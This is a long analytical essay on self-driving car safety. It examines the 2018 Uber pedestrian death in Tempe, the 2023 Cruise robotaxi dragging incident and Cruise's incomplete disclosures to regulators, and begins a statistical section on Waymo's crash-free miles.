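By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, for a total of around 560,000 miles. Uber's software still could not reliably handle a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

Jaywalking was a known hazard. Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, cyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians on a closed course. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. Where Herzberg crossed, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, with signs telling people not to cross there.

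Several things could have hidden the problem during those laps. Few people walked along that part of Mill Avenue. A 24-hour count three months later found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and a nearby concert probably inflated those numbers. Most jaywalkers would have been out of the way before the car arrived. When one was not, a careful safety driver would have braked to protect the pedestrian. Engineers could then find out what the software would have done only by replaying the takeover in a simulator. Many uneventful laps are therefore weak evidence that the software can handle the rare person who is in the way.

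Measuring the classifier's accuracy might not have revealed the problem either. Engineers could have tested the classifier on thousands of separate images and found that it was usually right, then tested path prediction on objects with stable, correct labels and found that it worked well too. Neither test would have shown what happened when the label changed several times in three seconds and the software discarded the tracking history each time. A classifier that learns from examples will make some mistakes, so to validate the system, engineers have to feed those mistakes through the rest of it and check whether the car still brakes.

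Uber could have tested for the shifting labels and late braking away from public roads. It already had a closed course and motorised dummies. Sending a dummy with a bicycle across the track at night, many times and at slightly different angles, would probably have exposed both problems. Engineers could also have deliberately changed the labels in a simulator. Neither method would have covered every strange object a car might meet, but a pedestrian crossing the road is one of the first cases a test plan should include.

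According to the NTSB, Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended that the company consistently require new software to pass offline tests and a broader set of track tests before using it on public roads. The audit also called for an independent system that would brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent. In March 2018, Uber had no active independent braking system and its software was not designed to expect jaywalkers, and the company was relying on the safety driver to compensate for both.

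## The 2018 Tempe death: why the safety driver did not stop the car

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the Volvo. She was 44, had worked for Uber since the previous June and had driven this loop 73 times with the software on. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez throughout the trip, and NTSB investigators used the video to measure how long she looked away from the road. The car was on public roads for almost 39 minutes before the crash and moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34% of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, on the same part of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

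In the three minutes before the impact, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up with about a second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and the video shows her taking a phone out of her backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console.

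Her lawyers later gave a different account, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her right knee (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The streaming records can't settle this, because they establish only that the show was playing, not that she was watching it. Her glances towards the console, where she had put a phone, fit the NTSB's version better. In both accounts she was looking at a phone instead of the road, but if the lawyers were right, Uber would bear more of the responsibility because its own messages would have distracted her.

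### How long an attentive driver had

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, depending on when the driver first looked in the right place. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend tend to watch their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) away. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, where a driver would normally be looking. According to the NTSB, full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time.

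This figure is probably too low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time until impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one travelling at a constant speed. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 9 m/s² there, which would stop it from 45 mph in about 22 metres. By the author's calculation, a driver on the straight had about 2.6 seconds before she had to brake. One who saw Herzberg as soon as the radar detected her had about 4.2 seconds.

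The street was bright enough for a driver to see Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, a police officer of similar height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at the edge of the left-turn lane while another officer drove the Volvo towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. The test was easy because the driver knew somebody was there and had plenty of time to look, but an attentive driver in Vasquez's seat would have needed to see Herzberg from less than half that distance.

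Unlike an ordinary driver, a safety driver who sees a pedestrian ahead expects the car to brake, as it usually does, and may wait to see whether it will. To stop gently, at 3 m/s², the car would have started braking about 67 metres from Herzberg. If Vasquez had been watching and had waited until that point, she would have had about 2.2 seconds to realise that the car wasn't slowing and brake fully. Distracted drivers in the Virginia Tech study Google cited needed five to eight seconds, but 2.2 seconds was probably enough for somebody already watching the road with a foot above the brake, as Uber required. Even braking a little too late would have reduced the speed of the impact.

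### One operator and an unwatched camera

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside with a laptop and recorded anything unusual the car did. According to the NTSB's operations report, the second operator also called out road signs and talked to the base. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, and Vasquez started driving alone on 25 October. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver to do, and that merging the jobs let it put more cars on the road.

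The second operator could have spotted a hazard that the driver missed. Vasquez also probably would not have played a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat to see it. Merging the two jobs gave the remaining operator more reason to look away, because after each takeover the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds and she was supposed to press one.

Uber could have replaced some of that supervision by watching the video from the camera pointed at Vasquez. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely did. Uber said that managers made random spot checks, but it had no record of how often. It also said the checks usually followed a report of a broken rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage.

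Uber made few checks on its operators, but the results should have worried the company. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Using a phone while operating a test car was a critical infraction that, under Uber's policy, would end in dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. The real number was probably higher, since Uber seldom looked at the video unless somebody complained, and its Tempe site alone had 254 operators.

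Vasquez knew Uber's phone policy, which the company had gone over in her first week of training. She had signed a form agreeing to follow its driver policies, though not a separate form about phones. On the night of the crash, she drove past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* (2023).

The NTSB judged Uber's safety culture to be inadequate. The term refers to the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation manages risk. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, including engineers who worked on the technical safety of the system, but it had no operational safety division and no written safety plan. Its head of operations also had to act as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management. Uber applied its own rules loosely. Its policy required a drug test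 before employment and another after a crash, but Vasquez had neither, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, but since Uber missed these tests, it may well have skipped other checks too.

The car did not alert Vasquez when it began suppressing the brakes. An alert at that point would probably not have saved Herzberg, since Vasquez looked up about 0.2 seconds later anyway. An earlier warning could have helped. If City Safety had been on and had sounded its alarm at the time Volvo's simulation predicted, Vasquez would have had about 1.2 seconds to look up and brake hard enough to stop, by the author's calculation.

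### Why people stop watching

People who monitor machines tend to fail in two ways. One is vigilance decline, in which someone trying to watch for rare events gets worse at noticing them over time, as when a tired driver stares at the road but doesn't register a pedestrian. The other is automation complacency, in which someone who has learned that the machine seldom fails checks it less often or less carefully, as when a driver reads her messages because the car always brakes.

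The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from several fields. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found it in 1993 among people monitoring a simulated industrial system, and Metzger and Parasuraman found it in air traffic control in 2001. The NTSB's own examples include the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket and two Tesla crashes. It also cites Davies and Parasuraman's *The Psychology of Vigilance* (1982) for the finding that matters most for test cars, that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails.

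Complacency is partly a reasonable response to experience. Someone who has checked a machine a thousand times and found nothing wrong has evidence that it is reliable, and most people in her position would check less often. This does little harm when failures develop slowly, as on a ship, where an officer can safely look away from the instruments for five seconds. But a safety driver may have only two seconds to act, so she has to keep checking every second or two, however reliable the car has been.

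The television show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached the public road, which suggests that Vasquez's attention did not simply fade during the trip. Complacency built up over 73 laps is a more plausible explanation, and the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect" of it. But the NTSB analyzed her glances on only one trip. That analysis doesn't show whether she watched the road carefully in her first weeks and gradually stopped, as the theory predicts, or had watched television from the start, as some people would in any dull job where nobody was checking.

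Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the report that Uber's managers had become complacent too. He thought they removed the second operator partly because testing was going so well, though Uber's stated reasons were the tablet and the wish to run more cars. Still, managers who see few accidents can become complacent for much the same reason as drivers who see the car make few mistakes.

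### When better software makes testing more dangerous

The rate at which a supervised test car has dangerous failures that nobody catches is the product of two numbers:

uncaught failures per mile = dangerous software failures per mile × chance that the driver misses one

Better software does not always make testing safer, because as failures become rarer, the driver tends to grow complacent and miss a larger share of them. The figures in this table are invented to show what can happen.

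| Dangerous software failures | Share the driver misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the first row and the second, the software fails a tenth as often but the driver becomes 20 times more likely to miss a failure, so uncaught failures become twice as common. In general, improving the software makes testing safer only if its failure rate falls by a larger factor than the driver's chance of missing a failure rises. The driver can't miss more than every failure, so once the software fails less than once in a million miles, the car is safer than it was at the start even if she is asleep. The dangerous period is in the middle, when the software is reliable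 enough that the driver's attention lapses but still fails too often to go unsupervised.

Vasquez's record gives an idea of how soon that period could begin. Her 73 laps of the 11.2-mile loop took 18% of her 234 hours at the wheel, so she averaged about 19 mph. At that speed, she would have covered roughly 2,900 miles in her 152 hours with the software on. If the software had failed dangerously once every 1,000 miles, she would have dealt with about three failures and might have expected more. At one failure every 10,000 miles, about three in four operators with her experience would never have seen one, and would have known of the danger only from their training.

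While the car was moving, the safety driver was looking down about a third of the time. If failures needing an immediate response had come at random moments during that driving, she could have caught at most about two thirds of them, far fewer than Uber was relying on her to catch.

Multiplying the software's average miss rate by the driver's can also make the risk look too low. A person in dark clothes crossing an unlit road at night is harder for cameras to recognise and for a driver to see. If the software tends to fail where people also fail, the driver will miss a larger share of its failures than her overall record suggests. The relevant rate is how often she misses a hazard that the software has already missed.

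Companies rarely know how often their safety drivers miss a failure. They can count the times a driver took over, but if she misses a failure and nobody is in the way, there may be no takeover or crash to count. A company could estimate the number by staging failures on a closed course after hours of uneventful driving, without telling drivers when to expect them. Uber's track training with dummies was a weaker test, because the trainees were looking out for hazards. An operator who brakes for every dummy in her second week may react more slowly after her 73rd lap.

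### The NTSB's verdict and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

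Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the question of charges to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

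Polk did not clear Vasquez. Smart Cities Dive reported that Polk thought the collision video was probably misleading and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (Billeaud). Because she pleaded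 guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

### Whether blaming the driver hides a design failure

An analysis published by Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself. The NTSB described at length how badly people supervise automation, then concluded that the safety driver had caused the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly in such a situation.

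As a safety driver, Vasquez had to watch the road whatever the car's automation level. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as Level 3, which would help her case if it meant that she could stop watching the road, but the NTSB describes the intended system as Level 4.

The case against Vasquez is strong. She knew the phone rule and broke it for the whole trip, starting before she reached the public road. Research on vigilance explains why someone who is trying to watch can fail to notice a pedestrian, but Vasquez wasn't trying for about a third of the time the car was moving. Ordinary reactions would have been enough if she had been looking ahead at some point in the two or three seconds when braking would still have worked. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look away from the road a clear example of deliberate distraction.

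The safety driver chose to look away, but her behaviour was unsurprising. Some of Google's volunteers had done the same in 2012 or 2013, even though they knew they were on camera. Uber had caught 18 of its own operators breaking its phone rule, although it rarely checked. A company with hundreds of people doing a monotonous job alone at night should assume that some will use their phones, and design its tests so that nobody dies when they do. Uber had instead removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and left most of the operator video unwatched.

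So the NTSB did not contradict itself, because a person's conduct can be both predictable and wrong. But it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's decisions as contributing factors, which made it easy to treat the crash as one employee's misconduct. Billeaud's news report, for example, describes her failure as the main cause. Uber's decisions matter more for preventing another crash, because firing Vasquez would have removed one inattentive driver but left Uber with no reliable way to find the others.

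The criminal outcome is harder to defend as a division of responsibility. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, which is much easier with a video of one person looking at a phone than with a series of management decisions that each had a business or technical reason. That may explain why only Vasquez faced charges, but it doesn't mean she contributed more to the danger than the people who decided she should work alone.

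### Two operators and a chime

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car again and renamed them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over when necessary. The other used the tablet and helped watch the road. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, an operator could drive for up to ten hours and had to take a break only after four and a half.

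Adding a second person to supervise the car can help a great deal or very little. If each person misses one failure in 50, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 2,500. But two people in the same car look at the same dark road, may be talking to each other, and may each relax because the other is watching. If the second person catches only half of what the first one misses, the pair will miss one failure in 100, which is half the risk with twice the staff. A passenger also can't brake as quickly as the driver, and may have to shout a warning first. Still, a passenger may prevent more missed failures by keeping the driver off her phone than by spotting hazards.

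Uber also installed a new camera system that tracked whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road. If they looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber described the system as a coaching tool.

On its own, the chime might not have prevented the Tempe crash. Vasquez last looked down six seconds before the impact. If the system had waited three seconds before sounding, the author estimates that she would have had under two seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake. If it had waited five, she would already have been looking up. But the chime would almost certainly have sounded when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor could then have called her off the road. With a three-second limit, it would have sounded about seven times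 in the last three minutes. Few people would keep watching a show with that many interruptions, and an operator who knew about the system probably wouldn't start one.

The chime would have missed 16 of Vasquez's last 23 looks, because they were shorter than three seconds. A system that added up the time spent looking away over a minute or two would catch that pattern too. A camera also measures only where a driver's eyes are pointing, not whether the driver is paying attention. It works well against phone use but does little about vigilance decline, because a bored driver can face the road for an hour without setting off the chime and still be slow to notice that the car isn't braking.

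Uber also changed its management. It created a separate safety department, hired highly experienced safety managers to run it, and moved operator training there from the operations department. It made each operator sign the phone policy and allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but in May 2019 Uber expected to need another four or five years to complete its safety management system.

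## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, with no one at the wheel

After the Tempe crash, Uber put two people in every test car. Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, had been offering robotaxi rides in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel since September 2021. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to expand. A week later, a Cruise car entered an intersection on a green light, failed to yield to a fire engine with its siren on, and collided with it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by limiting the number of Cruise cars on the road.

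At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission after blacking out parts of Exponent's. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined them into a single timeline. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives the details, and the shorter *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) sets out the argument. Koopman warns readers to assume that reports paid for by Cruise put the company in the best possible light.

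The robotaxi had been waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with a Nissan beside it on the left. Both moved off when the light turned green. The pedestrian then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal, walking from the robotaxi's right to its left.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at 5.5 mph |
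| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it; it is at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
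| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

### The collision in the next lane

When the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk, Cruise's software correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before it arrived, and the car kept accelerating. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and he thinks this applies whatever the signal shows. Many human drivers would have accelerated too, but the car had more than doubled its speed by the time she was out of its lane, leaving less time to react to anything unexpected.

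At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. The software did not use this information. It predicted other road users' movements to keep the robotaxi clear of them, and did not account for collisions between them. Even as the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the software predicted that neither would enter the robotaxi's lane.

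Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. The software only needed to slow down when somebody was about to be hit a few feet away. It didn't need to predict where the pedestrian would land, which would have been very hard.

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software began to lose track of the pedestrian. It classified her correctly only now and then as she tumbled over the Nissan and into the road, and the last correct classification came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because its software detected an object ahead that it could not identify. Cruise's software treated any such object as a possible pedestrian, which was a much safer rule than Uber's. But it had no way to infer that a pedestrian it had lost track of a second earlier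 was probably still nearby.

Cruise later wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman, citing a page of Exponent's analysis, says the car would have avoided it by braking as soon as she entered the lane.

The published figures narrowly support Koopman. A car travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second) and braking at 8 m/s², hard braking on a dry road, stops in about 4.2 metres. The pedestrian was 6.6 metres ahead. That left the software 2.3 metres, or slightly under 0.3 seconds, to apply the brakes fully, but it took 0.53 seconds to send the command. Meeting that deadline would have left almost no time to rule out a false alarm, so the delay is a less serious fault than the failure to slow down earlier.

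### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to how severe it seemed. After hitting a person with its front, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side impact, it was supposed to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over into the outermost lane and stopping out of the way of traffic.

The software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. She was by then so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

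The collision software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Better pedestrian recognition would not have corrected this, because the software already treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent therefore names the mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the dragging, and does not count the intermittent classification as a contributing factor.

The car would not have moved without a second error, which was in Cruise's map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop, and the car drove on after a twentieth of a second.

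A camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, a wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. Two seconds later, the difference in wheel rotation triggered a response to an apparent wheel fault, which gradually stopped the car. The software never established that anyone was underneath it. Without the fault response, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

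### What a safety driver could have changed

A safety driver could not have prevented the first impact by reacting when the pedestrian landed in the lane, because people need longer than 0.3 seconds to see a hazard and press the brake. The driver would have had to respond earlier, to what was happening in the Nissan's lane.

A human driver would have had time to stop before hitting the pedestrian. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres short of the place where it later struck her, judging by its speeds over the next 2.9 seconds. It needed about 4 metres to stop. That left a driver roughly 2.4 seconds to start braking hard, similar to what an attentive driver had in Tempe. Exponent thinks reasonable drivers would probably not have had enough time once the Nissan struck her, and mentions surprise, glare and the windscreen pillar blocking the view. That is hard to reconcile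 with the distances, unless the driver waited to see where she would land. Many people would brake at once if they saw somebody hit in the next lane.

A very cautious driver might have slowed even earlier, when the pedestrian stopped in front of the Nissan, and Koopman argues that a safety driver could have begun to stop then. This is less certain, because the robotaxi's own lane was clear and the car was behaving normally, so the driver may have seen nothing to correct. In Google's collision with the bus, the safety driver had watched the danger develop and made the same wrong prediction as the software. An attentive safety driver would probably have prevented the first impact or reduced its force, though not every attentive driver would have.

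A safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Anyone in the driver's seat would have felt the impact and the wheel going over something, and had 1.8 seconds before the car moved off again. Most drivers would have had a foot on the brake by then. If Cruise's cars worked like Uber's, braking would also have switched off the software. Even a driver who did nothing until the car began to move could have stopped it sooner. Exponent concluded that an alert human would have found out what had happened before driving on.

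The driver would not have needed to be watching the road, either, because the collision would have alerted even someone looking at a phone. Vasquez, by contrast, had no alarm to tell her that the Uber car was failing to brake. A bored safety driver is much more likely to catch a failure that follows a collision than one that comes without warning, so the dragging is better evidence than the first impact for Koopman's claim that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

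Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona, who connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. The car had requested help but did not wait for a response. If the software had kept the car still until a remote assistant had looked through its cameras, she would not have been dragged, even with no driver on board. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision that may have injured someone. Neither report mentions anyone from Cruise calling the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

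### What Cruise showed and told each agency

From the first night, Cruise argued that a human driver had caused the crash. The police found the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault, and they also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. Early news reports had left out the Nissan, and Cruise had video that proved them wrong.

Koopman replies that the Nissan's driver played no part in starting the dragging, and that both vehicles had failed to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He adds that blaming others does not relieve a company of its duty to reduce risk, since other road users will always make mistakes. His point about the dragging is the strongest, because the Nissan put the pedestrian in the robotaxi's lane but did not cause the robotaxi to drive on with her underneath.

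According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders became so absorbed in correcting the news reports that they neglected everything else. They knew about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, reported it in a 77-person internal chat channel. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. Notes from preparing for a call with NHTSA show that a company lawyer considered it the "biggest issue".

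Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions.

| Audience | When | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 3 October, morning | Played the video over a poor connection; did not mention the dragging |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | Played a video that kept cutting out; did not mention the dragging; sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
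| DMV | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed which video it played; did not mention the dragging; uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | Described the crash by phone; did not mention the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | Played the full video several times; confirmed the movement when asked |
| Reporters | 3 October | Showed a clip that ended at the impact; said the car had stopped immediately afterwards |
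| CPUC | 19 October | Sent the full video; described the pull-over in writing but not the dragging |

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remember playing the full video, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer did not resolve the disagreement. The CPUC's analyst swore that Cruise never offered her the video on 3 October, while the employee who phoned her says he did. Quinn Emanuel sensibly treats which video the DMV saw as a secondary question. Whatever the video showed, Cruise employees could have told the officials in one sentence that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

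The written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad internet connection had no effect on them. NHTSA's Standing General Order calls for a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October left out the dragging. A paralegal prepared both with little supervision, although a senior lawyer and the communications director were supposed to approve the first. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

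Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would be odd if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the government. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and it also heard that an employee had said after the DMV meeting that they had "dodged a bullet". A little over a year after the crash, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise probably had no plan to conceal the dragging permanently, but it let several agencies go on without knowing about it, and its admission in the criminal case makes it hard to blame the whole failure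 on poor coordination.

The silence also made the public less safe. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Cars with the same collision software kept driving in California for three more weeks. The DMV had the power to stop them, but it did not have a copy of the full video for the first ten days.

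### Permits, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. The department said it acted because the car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet could not respond safely to a pedestrian, and because Cruise's omission had hindered oversight. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. Within days it had stopped driverless operations everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled 950 cars to change the collision software.

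Vogt and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In all, 11 employees involved in the briefings left the company. In December 2023, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million and accept at least two years of extra oversight. Cruise had to report regularly on where and how far its cars drove, whether a safety driver was on board, what had changed in the software and which traffic laws the cars had broken. A review of its earlier crash reports had found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. In the criminal case, Cruise was fined another $500,000 and entered a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge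 if it broke the terms. Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle with the CPUC, which eventually fined it $112,500. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

General Motors at first tried to rescue Cruise by taking close control of a subsidiary it had largely left alone (Fortune, 2024). But in December 2024 it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in its own cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

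Koopman argues that the lack of openness hurt Cruise far more than the dragging itself. He may be right about the public reaction and the dismissals. But the DMV's order was also based on what the car had done, and a full account on the first morning might have led to an earlier suspension. Openness would have given Cruise a better chance of getting its permits back and allowed the DMV to protect other pedestrians in the meantime.

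### Testing what a car does after a collision

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the bad map label, the car's systems largely worked as Cruise had designed them, but the design was inadequate for the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. Checking each part for defects won't find this kind of problem, so validation has to cover situations in which a rule works as designed but causes harm.

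By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so Cruise had no earlier example from the road of how the software behaved after such an injury. Driving more miles would have been a very slow way to find the software's fault.

Miles driven with a safety driver would have been even less useful, because a competent driver keeps the car still after a collision, so the automated pull-over never runs.

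Engineers can test this behaviour without waiting for a crash. On a closed course, they can place a dummy against the bumper or under the car in many positions, including some where the lidars detect only a limb. In a simulator, they can feed the software a false side impact or a wrong map label and check whether the car stays where it is. They can also collect camera images of dummies' legs sticking out from under a car, which Koopman suspects Cruise's training data lacked.

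It would have been safer for the car to stay still after hitting an unidentified object until a human had checked. Cruise's software could have done this without recognising the legs, because it already assumed that such an object might be a person. The stopped car would have blocked a lane, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, though the published part of Exponent's report does not give a reason. Blocking a lane for a minute is justified when somebody may be under the car. But a car stopped on a railway crossing may need to move, so a rule of always staying still would need testing too.

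Cruise told NHTSA that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. As with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, the engineers already knew how the car should have responded. The DMV would not consider restoring the permits until Cruise demonstrated how it had tested and validated its changes, and analysed whether the car's movement after its first stop posed an unreasonable risk.

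## Waymo's crash record and how many miles prove a car safe

By Cruise's count, its cars drove more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. That was too few miles to show that the cars hit pedestrians less often than human drivers do. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, which is enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not its fatal crashes.

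### The arithmetic of crash-free miles

Suppose a car has crashes of some kind at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). If the rate is high, a long clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high rate. To find the highest rate that is still believable, set the chance of the clean record at 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

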